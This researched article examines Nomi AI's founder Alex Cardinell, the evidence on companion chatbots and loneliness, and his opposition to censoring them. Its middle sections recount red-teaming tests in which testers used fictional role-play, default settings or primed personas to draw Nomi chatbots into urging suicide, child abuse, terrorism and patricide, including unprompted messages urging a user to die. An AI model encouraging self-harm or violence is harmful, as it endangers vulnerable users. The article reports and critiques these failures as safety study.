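# Alex Cardinell of Nomi AI on moderating companion chatbots

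## What is Nomi, and why does Alex Cardinell think it helps lonely people?

Alex Cardinell is an American software entrepreneur who founded Nomi in 2023 and runs it through a small company, Glimpse AI. Nomi is an adults-only service for creating companion chatbots, which are meant for an ongoing personal relationship, such as friendship or romance, rather than for tasks. Cardinell believes these relationships ease loneliness. He also thinks a company should not censor them, largely because he believes the conversations do people good. His stance on censorship drew wide attention in 2025, when a podcaster and an academic separately reported that Nomi chatbots had encouraged suicide and violence.

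Nomi entered a market with many competitors. Replika, one of the earliest companion services, launched in 2017. By mid-2025, the research firm Appfigures counted nearly 350 companion apps in the Apple and Google stores, according to CNBC's *What am I falling in love with?* (2025). Survey figures in Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026) suggest that far more people try these chatbots than become attached to them. Nearly 80% of Americans and Britons aged 18 to 34 had some experience of chatbots for companionship, but fewer than 10% of those aged 25 to 34, the most attached age group, felt a bond with one. Even popular services can fail. Character.AI told CNBC in 2025 that it had more than 20 million monthly users, but Harrison Dupré (2026), in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*, reported the company's collapse the following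 October.

### How a company shapes what a chatbot writes

A companion chatbot's replies come from a language model, an AI system that learns patterns from large amounts of text. A company can steer the model by fine-tuning it, training it further to change how it behaves, or through a system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before the user's messages. The company can also add a filter, software outside the model that checks users' messages or the model's replies and can block them. Some filters look for keywords. Others use a classifier, a program that sorts text or images into categories such as "self-harm" and "not self-harm". A guardrail is any measure, inside the model or around it, that limits what a chatbot says or does. A user who tries to talk a model past its guardrails is attempting a jailbreak. When developers deliberately look for harmful or unintended behaviour,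 it is called red-teaming.

Commercial companies rarely publish these details, but academics who build their own chatbots do. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) describes Jessie, a companion the researchers ran on OpenAI's models. An early system prompt described Jessie as "creative, interesting, very talkative". In a later version, an OpenAI classifier checked the conversation for explicit content, and the researchers' software replaced any flagged message with "Harmful content" before the model received it. The researchers added this filter so that OpenAI would not ban their account.

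### Cardinell and his company

The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, reports that Cardinell grew up in Bel Air and Towson, near Baltimore, and built websites and computer games as a child. In middle school he became absorbed in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), in which the computer scientist Ray Kurzweil predicted that machine intelligence would surpass human intelligence and merge with it. He studied computer science at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh and left to found technology companies. He told CNBC that he had wanted to launch a companion app as early as 2018, but that the technology was not ready until the generation of models behind ChatGPT.

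He also told both outlets that members of his extended family had died by suicide, and that this led him to ask what AI could do for mental health. The Banner reported that he came to believe a single relationship can change everything for someone who feels alone. He told CNBC about places "where there is a gap" and how AI might close it.

The company is tiny, with seven full-time employees according to the Banner and a team of eight according to CNBC. It has no outside investors, and Cardinell told CNBC that it is a poor fit for venture capitalists because they may see the app as "not safe for work". Its largest cost is computing power, which subscriptions pay for. Free users can talk to one chatbot and send a limited number of messages a day. A subscription costs about $100 a year and includes unlimited messages, voice features, generated images and up to ten companions.

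Cardinell treats the subscription as an ethical advantage. He told CNBC that companies funded by advertising have "weird incentives" to hold users' attention and may end up training a chatbot to be "extremely clingy". He has a point about advertising, which Replika's founder, Eugenia Kuyda, also makes. But a subscription also gives a company a reason to encourage attachment, because a user who cannot bear to lose a companion renews.

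### The product

A new user picks the chatbot's gender, face and name and chooses whether it will be a friend, a mentor or a romantic interest. The company and its users call each chatbot "a Nomi". The user can then write its backstory, tastes, desires and boundaries, and describe the role-play they want. The Daily Dot's *I don't want fights* describes how Lee Stranahan, a radio host recovering from several strokes, did this. Users talk to a Nomi by text, voice message or phone call. They can also put several Nomis in a group chat and set how often a Nomi messages first. Much of the role-play is not romantic. In CNBC's article, for example, Scott Barr has tea every day with a boisterous chipmunk named Hootie.

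Nomi allows sexual text but not graphically explicit images, although users sometimes get them by jailbreak, according to Digital Trends' *Nomi is one of the most unsettling (and amazing) apps*. The company's slogan is "An AI companion with memory and a soul". An earlier version included the word "uncensored", which the company later removed, according to The Daily Dot.

Memory is the feature that Cardinell talks about most. The company promises both short-term and long-term memory in Nomi's App Store listing, and Cardinell told CNBC that the chatbots are "constantly editing their own memory" based on past conversations. How this works inside Nomi is a trade secret, but the Jessie chatbot gives an idea of the general method. After every ten messages from a user, the software that De Freitas and colleagues wrote asked the model to summarise what it had learned about that person in at most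 200 words, stored the summary, and fed it back into later conversations. Software that keeps rewriting its notes in this way can drop details. Cardinell acknowledged gaps in memory in May 2024 on the New York Times podcast Hard Fork, in the episode *Meet Kevin's A.I. Friends*, and called them "immersion breaking". The Digital Trends reviewer had a Nomi that often lost track of its own gender.

Axios' *The AI boyfriend business is booming* (2024) described Nomi's model as an in-house model that draws on several open-source ones. Cardinell told Digital Trends that the company had trained it "on our own data". Together, these descriptions suggest that the company fine-tuned existing models rather than building one from scratch, as one would expect from a staff of seven or eight.

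Fine-tuning a model for warmth has side effects, and Cardinell acknowledged one on Hard Fork. Co-host Kevin Roose, who had spent a month with 18 chatbots from six apps, asked why companions he had set up as platonic friends kept turning romantic. Cardinell answered that design decisions have second-order and third-order effects. A model trained never to reject a user's romantic overtures, and to make the user feel loved, may drift towards romance without any overture. The husband of a University of Baltimore researcher had a similar experience when the couple tried Nomi for The Banner. His new companion sent him a picture of itself in underwear while he was still expecting little more than small talk.

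How many people use Nomi, and for how long, is harder to establish than it should be. The published figures measure different things.

| Figure | Who gave it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| "Hundreds of thousands of users" | Roose on Hard Fork, May 2024 | Users, with no definition |
| 120,000 downloads | MIT Technology Review, 2025 | Copies of the app, which leaves out people who use a browser |
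| "Millions of registered users" | CNBC, August 2025 | Accounts, including abandoned ones |
| More than a million people | The company, to The Banner | Anyone who has ever tried a Nomi |
| 41 minutes a day | MIT Technology Review, 2025 | Average time per user |
| "Multiple hours per day" | Cardinell on Hard Fork, May 2024 | His estimate for an active user |

None of these figures is Nomi's number of monthly users, which is needed for a comparison with Character.AI. The two time figures could both be true if a small group of heavy users spends much longer on the app than a larger group of brief visitors. Cardinell said he had no exact number, so his estimate deserves less weight. Still, even 41 minutes a day is a long time to spend on one app.

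### The argument from loneliness

Cardinell's central claim is that "everyone has some area of loneliness," as he told The Banner, disputing the stereotype of a friendless young man in his parents' basement. On Hard Fork he said that Nomi has no median user. About 60% of users were male and 40% female, he said, and their ages were spread almost evenly. A majority chose the romantic setting, though he thinks of romance as including the other categories, since people also go to a partner for friendship and to vent.

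He then described several groups of users. Some are exploring something they have told nobody, such as a person who is beginning to realise that they are gay or bisexual, and who may be lonely only in that respect. Carers, another common group, may have plenty of friends but feel unable to bring up the same illness week after week, because sympathy runs out. Older people who are divorced, widowed or gravely ill may need more support than those around them can give. Other users simply want an interactive story in the evening, and several told him they had cancelled Netflix.

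He uses these cases to answer the charge that chatbots displace people. On Hard Fork, he said it is "almost never the case" that users replace humans with AI; the AI fills a gap where they have nobody. He told Digital Trends much the same about "the average person using Nomi". He told The Banner that AI "cannot fully end loneliness" because people still crave touch and connection, but he thinks it can "really, really change" it.

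The Hard Fork hosts pressed Cardinell on attachment. Casey Newton, Roose's co-host, suggested that a companion that never contradicts or teases anyone would change what people, especially the young, expect of each other. Cardinell replied that he saw the opposite in users who had disliked themselves and learned from a Nomi that they were worth something. He added that Nomi is closed to minors. Its age assurance (any method of establishing a user's age) consists of asking people to confirm that they are 18 or older, which The Banner called an honor system. He preferred to trust the model's judgement over a scripted crisis referral, which displays a helpline or other support when suicide or self-harm comes up in a chat. He allowed that a referral could appear alongside the chatbot's reply.

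Newton's objection survives that answer, I think it fair to say of any reader who compares it with Cardinell's later remarks.

In 2026 Cardinell told Axios that sycophancy, a model's tendency to affirm whatever the user says, remained the hardest problem in companion AI. A companion that affirms everything is very close to the one Newton described.

### What researchers have measured

The best evidence for Cardinell's side comes from the experiments with Jessie. In one, De Freitas and colleagues asked people to spend 15 minutes talking to the chatbot, talking to a stranger, watching YouTube or doing nothing, and measured their loneliness before and after. Average loneliness fell from about 34 to 27 points among the 54 people in the analysis who knowingly talked to a chatbot, and from 38 to 31 among the 46 who talked to a stranger. YouTube made no significant difference, and people who did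 nothing became lonelier. The effect size, *d*, is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores, and by convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. It was 0.25 for the chatbot and 0.24 for the stranger. The groups were small, partly because about half of the 601 recruits failed a comprehension check, but the result held when the researchers included them.

In a longer experiment in 2024, 314 people completed a week of daily 15-minute chatbot conversations, while 362 others only reported how lonely they felt. Loneliness dropped slightly after each conversation, with a *d* of 0.20 over the week. But it also fell from day to day in the group without a chatbot, so the daily decline is not evidence that the relief builds up.

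To find out why the chats helped, the same team randomly assigned 1,381 people to Jessie, to a formal assistant without emotional language, or to a chatbot that could handle only grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. Jessie reduced loneliness (*d* = 0.30), the assistant reduced it less (*d* = 0.07), and the limited chatbot had no detectable effect. Feeling heard explained much more of the difference than the chatbot's competence did. This finding fits Cardinell's view that people come for empathy and attention, and it probably supports his case more than any other.

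Devoted Nomi users, however, chat for much longer than fifteen minutes a day for a week. In 2025 Fang and colleagues at MIT, working with OpenAI, followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text or voice and to a kind of conversation. Those who chatted most each day tended to be lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable with other people at the end. Because participants chose how long to chat, the trial doesn't show whether heavy use made people lonely or whether people who were already lonely chatted more.

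*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed users for longer, surveying 1,182 Character.AI users and reaching 439 of them again about 12 months later. People who used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to keep doing so, and sustained use was associated with lower well-being. The link was very small, in that a user one standard deviation above average in initial intensity would score about 0.03 standard deviations lower on well-being a year later through sustained use. Spending less time with other people in person explained most of the association between later use and well-being.

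That last result bears directly on the claim that users turn to chatbots to fill gaps, not to replace people. Zhang and colleagues read it as consistent with displacement. But they measured chatbot use and in-person contact in the same follow-up survey, and the same pattern would appear if a person's friends had moved away in the meantime and the person then turned to a chatbot. The correlation would therefore also be expected if Cardinell is right. Distinguishing between these explanations would take a trial that assigned people to heavier or lighter use over many months and tracked their contact with others throughout.

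None of these three teams tested Nomi. Jessie had no long history with its users and no sexual role-play, ChatGPT is a general assistant, and Character.AI lets people move among many characters. Nomi's stronger memory might increase the relief, the dependence, or both.

### What users say

Cardinell has no trials to cite, so he relies on what users report. He told Axios that he had spoken with more than 10,000 of them. He told The Daily Dot that some had begun seeing a mental health professional because a Nomi urged them to. On Hard Fork, he described a user in a loveless marriage who found the motivation to exercise and lost about 30 pounds.

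Reporters have heard similar accounts from users. Nikolai Daskalov, a 61-year-old widower in Virginia, told CNBC that his Nomi, Leah, was the closest partner he had had since his wife died. Barr, who looks after an elderly aunt, talked to his Nomis while he was in hospital with a broken kneecap and said he did not know what he would have done without them. A university administrator in Illinois told The Banner that about 25 Nomis filled the space left by friends who had drifted away to raise families.

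There is no reason to doubt that these people feel helped. Their accounts show uses that a loneliness questionnaire would miss, but they cannot show how often Nomi helps. Cardinell meets users largely on Reddit and Discord, where enthusiasts gather, and a company official introduced The Banner to the man in Illinois. People who stopped using Nomi, or came to harm, are less likely to be found in either of these ways. When someone credits a Nomi with saving their life, their account is good evidence of what they believe and what the chatbot meant to them, but nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

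Some of the testimony also counts against Cardinell's view. He told CNBC that users "do not want a yes-bot", but Stranahan told The Daily Dot that after his divorce he did not want a partner who disagreed with him. Antonio, a 19-year-old student in Italy who had tried Nomi among other apps, told CNBC that chatbots were a symptom of loneliness, neither its cause nor its cure. Barr described himself as "getting more and more isolated" and his Nomis as company on the island. They may be giving him company he would otherwise lack, or making it easier for him to go without human company, and his account fits both possibilities equally well.

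## What did Nomi chatbots say in the 2025 tests, and how did the company reply?

Two people tested what Nomi would refuse to say: Al Nowatzki, who makes a podcast from his conversations with chatbots, and Raffaele Ciriello, a senior lecturer in business information systems at the University of Sydney. Both got a Nomi to encourage suicide. The company gave both roughly the same reply, that the user had manipulated the model. This explanation fits Ciriello's test better than Nowatzki's.

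### Nowatzki and "Erin"

MIT Technology Review published the first report, *An AI chatbot told a user how to kill himself* (Guo, 2025), on 6 February 2025. According to Guo, Nowatzki, a 46-year-old from Minnesota, had spent five months talking to a Nomi named Erin. He had chosen the romantic setting, a few personality traits and some interests, including Dungeons & Dragons. He calls himself a "chatbot spelunker", and on his podcast he gives dramatic readings of conversations in which he has pushed a language model into absurd situations. He says he does this partly to "mark off the dangerous spots". His wife had agreed to his talking to Erin, and he was not at risk of suicide.

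Nowatzki meant the story he built for Erin to be ridiculous. He led the chatbot into a love triangle with another woman, then told it that this woman had shot and killed it. Erin replied that it was dead and could no longer talk. Nowatzki answered that he could hear its voice in the wind and instructed it to communicate from the afterlife. In late January he wrote that he wanted to be where Erin was, and the chatbot encouraged him. He then spelled out that this would mean killing himself. The chatbot suggested methods and added detail when he asked for it. When he pretended to be losing his courage, it told him outright to kill himself.

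Harrison Dupré, in *When a Man's AI Girlfriend Encouraged Him to Kill Himself*, noted that Nowatzki seems to have introduced the violence. He did, but he also made it clear what he was proposing. Meetali Jain, a lawyer in a lawsuit against Character.AI over the suicide of a 14-year-old boy, told Guo that she found this explicitness incredible. Character.AI has argued that nobody mentioned suicide in the boy's final conversation with its chatbot, but nobody could argue that about Nowatzki's exchange with Erin. Nowatzki concluded that he had been talking to "a 'yes-and' machine", after the rule in improvised theatre that a performer accepts whatever a partner proposes and builds on it.

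He then wondered whether his plot or the traits he had picked had caused the result. In early February he created a second Nomi, Crystal, and left it on the default settings. He wrote to it about despair and suicidal thoughts, and he says it was recommending methods within six prompts. He had also switched on the feature that lets a Nomi send messages unprompted. The next day he found two new messages from Crystal, both urging him to kill himself.

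Nowatzki got the same result after changing several things at once, so it can't have required the plot, the chosen traits or the five months of history.

Guo also found older complaints on Nomi's Discord server, a chat forum for its users, going back to at least 2023. That November, one user wrote that a Nomi had enthusiastically joined a suicide pact, but backed away when pressed further and asked whether the user had been joking. Guo could not reach this person, and a forum post is weak evidence of what happened in a private chat. Unlike Nowatzki, however, these users were not recording a podcast, and they posted on the company's own server more than a year before he did.

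### What the company told Nowatzki and Guo

Nowatzki first posted his screenshots of Erin on the same Discord server. A volunteer moderator removed the post because it was sensitive and suggested he file a support ticket. In the ticket, he asked the company for a "hard stop" whenever a user mentioned suicide, or at least a message about 988, the American suicide and crisis line, attached to each reply.

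Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, tested 25 chatbots with three simulated teenage emergencies, one of them involving suicidal thoughts. General-purpose assistants referred the user to a specific resource in 22 of 30 conversations, while companion chatbots did so in 5 of 45. The paper reports these results by type of chatbot, not by product.

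A customer support specialist replied to Nowatzki's ticket, "We don't want to put any censorship on our AI's language and thoughts," and added that the company cared about the seriousness of suicide awareness. Nowatzki answered that chatbots have no thoughts or feelings and that there is nothing wrong with censoring them. He heard nothing more from the specialist. He could not take part in the Discord chat for a week, and nobody told him why.

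An unnamed support worker, not Cardinell, wrote the sentence about censorship to one customer, and it is not publicly known whether Cardinell had seen or approved it. He has argued against censorship himself on other occasions, in different words. Some coverage missed this distinction. In the headline of Harrison Dupré's article, Nomi's "creator" says that the chatbot "was working as intended", but that claim appears in none of the company messages Guo quoted.

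Guo asked Cardinell detailed questions about what the company had done in response to Nowatzki's conversation and the earlier complaints, whether Nomi allowed its chatbots to discuss suicide and self-harm, and what guardrails it had. He did not respond. In an email, an unnamed representative called suicide a subject with "no simple answers" and objected to "simple word blocks" and to blindly refusing sensitive conversations. The representative described the company's approach as "continually deeply teaching the AI to actively listen and care about the user".

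About Nowatzki in particular, the representative wrote that "malicious users" could still try to get around "Nomi's natural prosocial instincts". The company welcomed "white hat" reports, which come from people who look for weaknesses so that a company can fix them. Nowatzki's ticket looks very much like one. The representative did not explain what the prosocial instincts were or answer follow-up questions, and the company did not comment on Crystal's messages.

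### Was Nowatzki's test a jailbreak?

The company has a reasonable argument about the Erin conversation. Presenting a request as fiction is a common way to jailbreak a model, and Nowatzki told Guo that he was "pushing the limits". After months of improvising a ghost story, a model may well treat the next line as more of the story.

But role-play is an ordinary use of Nomi, so a guardrail that fails during role-play fails in normal use. People usually disguise their intent in a jailbreak, but at the decisive moment Nowatzki dropped the euphemism and wrote plainly that he would be killing himself. He also reported no refusal that he had to work around, telling Guo, "I never reached a limit."

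The argument is much weaker for Crystal, because he used no plot or custom traits and wrote the sort of thing a suicidal person might write. If a few messages about despair count as an attack on the model, so does a real plea for help. The messages that arrived the next day weaken the defence further, because nobody was pressing the model when it produced them. They followed from a conversation about a user's suicidal thoughts, which is exactly when a company would want its software to check a message before sending it.

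The count of six prompts is Nowatzki's own, and an experienced tester may steer a chatbot more than he realises. Guo had also asked Cardinell more or less directly what Nomi was meant to refuse. Without an answer, an outsider cannot tell whether Nowatzki got past a guardrail or there was none.

### Ciriello's test

The second report appeared in April 2025 on The Conversation, a site where academics write for the general public. Ciriello had studied companion chatbots for years. Earlier that year, a member of the public had emailed him extensive documentation of harmful output from Nomi, and he decided to test the service himself.

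Ciriello described his test in The Conversation's *An AI companion chatbot is inciting self-harm, sexual violence and terror attacks* (2025). He created a chatbot persona described as a minor, switched on explicit role-play and posed as an adult man. In a conversation of less than 90 minutes, the chatbot produced sexually abusive content and advice on harming a child. When Ciriello feigned guilt and suicidal thoughts and asked what to do, it encouraged him to end his life and gave instructions. When he wrote that he wanted to take other people with him, it encouraged a terrorist attack. It finished with racist abuse and calls for violence against minorities. He used a free account, which allowed 50 messages a day.

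The company's reply, which The Conversation printed in full and attributed to Nomi's developers, was sharper than the email to Guo. The company began by claiming that all major language models, including those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, "can be easily jailbroken". It said that it did not condone such misuse and was working to strengthen Nomi's defences, and that harmful content a model was coerced into writing did not reflect its "intended or typical behavior". The company said it had asked for evidence and been "denied", and concluded from this that the test was a "bad-faith jailbreak attempt" to "manipulate or gaslight the model". It added that Nomi was for adults only, and that several users had said it saved their lives.

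The editors inserted a note into this statement saying that they had sent Nomi a detailed summary of the conversation rather than a full transcript, to protect Ciriello's confidentiality and limit legal liability.

The jailbreak defence is stronger here than it was for Nowatzki. Ciriello set out to test harmful requests, and he chose a persona and a mode that pointed the model towards abuse from the first message. By the time he mentioned suicide, the conversation was already full of violence, and a language model tends to continue in the same vein. His test therefore shows very little about how the chatbot would ordinarily respond to a distressed person. Ciriello wrote that the chatbot escalated his most extreme requests, and he may well be right, but without the transcript readers cannot check who introduced each escalation or how hard he pushed.

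Even so, the company was wrong to treat a missing transcript as proof of bad faith, when it is only a reason to suspend judgement about what happened. Ciriello's motives also matter less than the company implied. The concern with suicide is a sincere, vulnerable user who isn't trying to trick anybody. Malicious users are the concern with terrorism and child abuse, and they would willingly spend an evening trying to jailbreak a chatbot, so the effort required is what matters. Ciriello needed less than 90 minutes, and the first thing a guardrail should have caught was the persona description he typed in.

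Cardinell himself commented four months later in *AI chatbots accused of encouraging teen suicide as experts sound alarm* (McLennan, 2025), a report for triple j hack, a current affairs programme of the Australian broadcaster ABC. McLennan had asked Nomi about Ciriello's tests. Ciriello told her that he had passed his material to the police and heard nothing back. Cardinell said in a statement that the company had released "a core AI update" addressing "many of the malicious attack vectors" she had described, so the reports were "likely outdated". This reply is more useful than the one in April because he treats the weaknesses as real enough to fix, and he doesn't claim to have addressed them all. His remarks about users whom Nomi had helped repeat the unsigned April statement almost word for word, so he may have been involved in writing that one too.

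### How often does this happen?

Two testers can show that a failure is possible, but not how common it was. Nowatzki got it from two chatbots with different settings, which suggests that it did not depend on one strange conversation. People who test a chatbot and get a sensible refusal rarely end up in the news, so the published cases are a selection of the worst. The sample would be too small even without that problem, since a chatbot that failed in only 22% of such conversations would still fail twice in a row about one time in twenty.

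A few researchers have tested Nomi more systematically, though not on a large scale. In *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, Clark (2025) posed as three troubled teenagers with ten chatbots and asked each chatbot to endorse six bad ideas, such as dropping out of school or dating an adult teacher. In his table, Nomi endorsed all of them except trying cocaine, which every chatbot opposed. Its five endorsements were the most of any chatbot. The totals in his text are one lower, which would give Nomi four, still the most.

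In one of Clark's cases, which resembles Erin's, a depressed girl wrote that she wanted to cross over and join her AI friends "in eternity". Both of the companion chatbots he tested, Nomi and Replika, supported her. Clark doubted that they had recognised the phrase as a euphemism for suicide. When self-harm was explicit, he found that all ten chatbots opposed it clearly and emphatically. That counts in Nomi's favour, but it seems to conflict with Nowatzki's report that plain talk of suicide brought encouragement within six prompts. The two findings could both be accurate, since the same model can answer differently from one conversation to the next and Clark's chats lasted only 15 to 30 minutes. Still, his finding is a good reason not to assume that Crystal's replies were typical.

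Testers from Stanford and Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews media for families, also posed as teenagers on Nomi, Character.AI and Replika. Stanford Medicine (2025) reported that they found it easy to draw out inappropriate dialogue about self-harm, violence and other subjects, though this does not show how often the chatbots produced it. Common Sense Media concluded in *AI Companions Decoded* (2025) that nobody under 18 should use such products.

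*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) used a design better suited to measuring a rate. The researchers had a language model play six people in suicidal crisis, from a teenager to an elderly person, at two stages, one with passive thoughts of suicide and one with an explicit plan. Each character had ten conversations per stage with each of eight chatbot set-ups, for a total of 960 conversations of 20 turns each. A second model flagged nine kinds of harmful behaviour, using definitions that six outside experts had reviewed. Character.AI and Replika averaged 15.1 flags per conversation, compared with 5.0 for the general assistants. The study did not include Nomi.

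The results bear on the company's claim that every major model can be jailbroken, because the simulated users were acting as people in crisis, not as attackers. Even the two safest assistants, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, drew at least one flag in nearly half of their conversations, so the company is right that no model is immune. But they averaged only about 2 and 1.5 flags per conversation, respectively, while Grok 4.3, also a general assistant, averaged 12 and did about as badly as the companions. The company's claim leaves out that developers evidently have a good deal of control over how often their models fail.

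Nobody appears to have repeated Nowatzki's or Ciriello's test on a version of Nomi known to include Cardinell's update. The closest test is one that triple j hack reported in September 2025. In ABC's *'We should kill him'* (2025), Samuel McCarthy, an IT professional from Victoria, described giving a Nomi an interest in violence and then posing as a 15-year-old who hated his father. The chatbot urged him to kill his father, and continued after he wrote that the situation was real. It also sent him sexual messages. Nomi's management did not respond to the programme.

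McCarthy's evidence is better documented than Ciriello's. He recorded his screen, and Henry Fraser, a law lecturer at Queensland University of Technology, saw the whole transcript, according to RNZ's *AI chatbot hatches murder scheme* (2025). But McCarthy, like Ciriello, had primed the persona, and his test concerned violence against someone else rather than suicide. ABC also gave no date for the conversation, so it may have taken place before the update. Later evidence on suicide comes from a regulator. In March 2026, the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) reported that Australia's eSafety Commissioner had found that Nomi and three other companion services failed to redirect prompts about suicide and self-harm to human support.

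## Why does Cardinell oppose censoring companion chatbots, and how strong is his case?

Cardinell has argued against censorship in several interviews, and his company has added to his case in an email and on its website. Together they make four claims. Cardinell argued on privacy grounds that a company should stay out of a user's chats as it would stay out of their bedroom. On its website, the company appealed to freedom of expression. In the email to Guo, an unnamed representative said that refusing to discuss difficult subjects does harm, and that the company prefers to teach its model to care about the user. Cardinell has said much the same on both points.

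### Privacy

When Digital Trends asked about explicit conversations, Cardinell said that chats with a Nomi should be uncensored. He argued that his company doesn't enter a user's bedroom and tell them how to treat a human partner, so it should not impose "its own subjective moral opinions" on private chats with an AI. The article probably appeared by about September 2024, since Digital Trends displayed it beside news from that month. His answer was about sex, and if that date is right, he gave it some months before Guo published the first of the suicide tests.

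On sex, the comparison is persuasive. The user is an adult, the scene is imaginary, and a software company seems to have little reason to disapprove. Cardinell also told Hard Fork that one user had told a Nomi about childhood abuse after telling nobody else, and that a ban on sexual subjects could have cut that person off in the middle of the story. Crude filters do have this weakness, because they can easily block a memory of abuse as if it were a request for abusive content.

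The comparison with the bedroom is flawed because a company designed one of the partners. Glimpse AI made the chatbot and decided how readily it agrees, flirts and goes along with a story. This mattered when the Digital Trends reviewer began an innocent role-play and then replied "go on" about a dozen times. By the end, the chatbot was describing a violent attack on another person, though it apologised when he objected. He hadn't asked for violence, so a guardrail against it would not have imposed anyone's morals on him.

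Cardinell has a better point if privacy also means that nobody is watching, since people may confide less if they think someone is monitoring them. But Nomi's memory already depends on keeping what users write. Cardinell told Hard Fork that "the data is there in some way", though the company collects little identifying information and users can go by pseudonyms. A classifier that checks messages for suicidal intent would process text that the company's software already processes, and no employee would have to see the result. Fine-tuning a model not to encourage suicide is even less intrusive, because the company does it before the conversation starts. Privacy is a good reason to keep staff from reading people's chats, but it doesn't justify leaving the model without guardrails.

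### Freedom of expression

In 2025 The Conversation quoted a company statement that "Nomi is built on freedom of expression" and that AI could reach its potential only by staying "unfiltered and uncensored". The company has dropped "uncensored" from its slogan, but a profile in The Banner, published after CNBC's August 2025 article, still referred to the company's promise of unfiltered and uncensored chats. The company seems to have kept that promise in place, whether or not the original wording is still on its website.

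The same profile makes the promise hard to take literally. According to The Banner, the company programs Nomis to steer conversations about sexual violence, child abuse and other crimes towards safer topics without breaking character. On Hard Fork in 2024, Cardinell had similarly described trying to instil "a moral code" in the chatbots, and said some subjects were so obviously unacceptable that he didn't need to name them. So the company does restrict what its chatbots write, and the disagreement is about which restrictions it should have.

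The company also leaves unclear whose expression it wants to protect. The support worker who answered the podcaster Nowatzki wrote of censoring the AI's "language and thoughts", as if the chatbot were the victim. Nowatzki replied that the company was giving its bots "illusory 'agency'" when it should be worrying about its users' well-being and about lawsuits. Meetali Jain, the lawyer in the Character.AI case, told Guo that what Nomi called censorship was just guardrails, the ordinary rules developers use to keep a language model from producing harmful output. She objected to portraying the chatbot as a sentient being that its makers can manage but never fully control. Jonathan May, a University of Southern California researcher who has built empathetic chatbots, called it "irresponsible" to ascribe a self to a model and thought Nomi's talk of a "soul" went far beyond normal marketing.

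These objections defeat the support worker's version of the argument. A better version would appeal to the user's freedom rather than the chatbot's thoughts. Adults may read and write dark fiction, and a company that sells interactive fiction has some reason to respect that. Cardinell leaned toward this version on Hard Fork when Roose suggested that people should not treat AI as human. He answered that humans are themselves only brains run by neurons, and that what matters is what a chatbot can do for its user. But by that standard, a message that urges a suicidal user to die has no merit.

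Free speech law would not help Cardinell's case much either. The First Amendment restrains the American government and doesn't stop a company from setting rules for its own product. The Conversation noted that the amendment also has exceptions, including one for incitement to violence. Axios reported in 2026 that courts hearing the Character.AI cases had treated the chatbot as a product rather than as protected speech.

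Futurism mocked the company's use of the word by asking whether a highway barrier censors the road. That is a fair answer to the support worker, but a little too simple for anyone defending users. A highway barrier stops only cars that are leaving the road, while a badly made filter also blocks users who are doing nothing wrong.

### The harm that refusals can do

The strongest part of the company's case is its warning that word blocks and blanket refusals can themselves do serious harm. The representative who gave Guo this warning did not say what the harm was in the passages Guo quoted. Cardinell was more specific in TechCrunch's *Nomi's companion chatbots will now remember things*. Some people probably download Nomi at one of the lowest points of their lives, he said, and "the last thing I want to do is then reject those users". He thinks people open up when they feel heard, and only then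 reconsider what they are planning. He hoped Nomi would push people to seek mental health care, and did not present it as a replacement for that care.

Replika is the best-known example of a companion company suddenly restricting its chatbots. In early 2023, the company stopped letting paying users exchange sexual messages with their Replikas. Mozilla's *Replika* (2024) attributed the change to complaints that the chatbots were coming on too strong and even turning abusive, while TechCrunch suggested that pressure from Italian regulators may have contributed. Some subscribers were heartbroken, according to Mozilla, and the company restored the feature for existing users only.

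*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) compared Reddit posts and comments from before and after the update. After it, users wrote more about sadness and loss, in the kind of language people use when a loved one has died, and some feared that their Replika would never be itself again. Terms related to mental health problems, mentions of refunds, and expressions of anger and disgust at the company also became more common. The researchers concluded that users were reacting to a loss of the companion's identity. They acknowledged that a before-and-after comparison can't establish the cause, and they followed it with an experiment using a hypothetical scenario.

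People who post on Reddit after an unpopular update are likely to be the most upset, so their posts may not reflect how the average user felt. Still, the posts are good evidence that restrictions can hurt people who are attached to a chatbot. Cardinell drew the same lesson, telling TechCrunch that users need to trust Nomi's developers "to not radically change things" as a way to limit the company's losses.

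But Replika took away something that its users had enjoyed for months and, in many cases, paid for. A chatbot that won't encourage suicide takes away nothing comparable, because nobody signs up for that encouragement. A company that had the guardrail from the start would also never have to introduce it suddenly to existing users. The harm to Replika's users is therefore weak evidence of what happens when a chatbot refuses a suicidal person's request.

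Evidence on that narrower question is thin, and some of it points the other way. Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) described how Sophie Rottenberg, before her death, confided in ChatGPT as an AI therapist called "Harry". Her mother, Laura Reiley, believes that without the chatbot Sophie would have shared more of her distress with her best friend, her therapist or her parents, and "might be alive today". Reiley's belief can't be tested, but it points to a risk that Cardinell's account leaves out. A person who feels heard by a chatbot may not go on to confide in other people.

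The representative was right that suicide has no simple answers. Techdirt's *Before We Blame AI For Suicide* cites a psychiatrist, Igor Galynker, who lost three patients to suicide in nearly 40 years of practice, none of whom had told him they intended to harm themselves. If specialists who know a patient can miss the danger, so will any classifier or fine-tuned model. We therefore shouldn't expect too much of guardrails when users hide their intent, but this doesn't excuse failures when users state it outright.

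### Three conversations and three guardrails

Whether a guardrail does more harm than good depends on the guardrail and the user. Three imaginary users illustrate this. The first is a novelist who wants help with a scene in which a character dies by suicide. The second is a distressed woman who sometimes wishes she would not wake up and wants to talk without being cut off. The third is a man who has spent weeks in a role-play and now says, out of character, that he intends to kill himself.

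The company could give each of them a keyword block, which stops any exchange containing a listed word. It could fine-tune the model to give a trained response that handles the subject well. Or it could add a helpline message, which shows a crisis referral beside the chatbot's reply without changing the reply.

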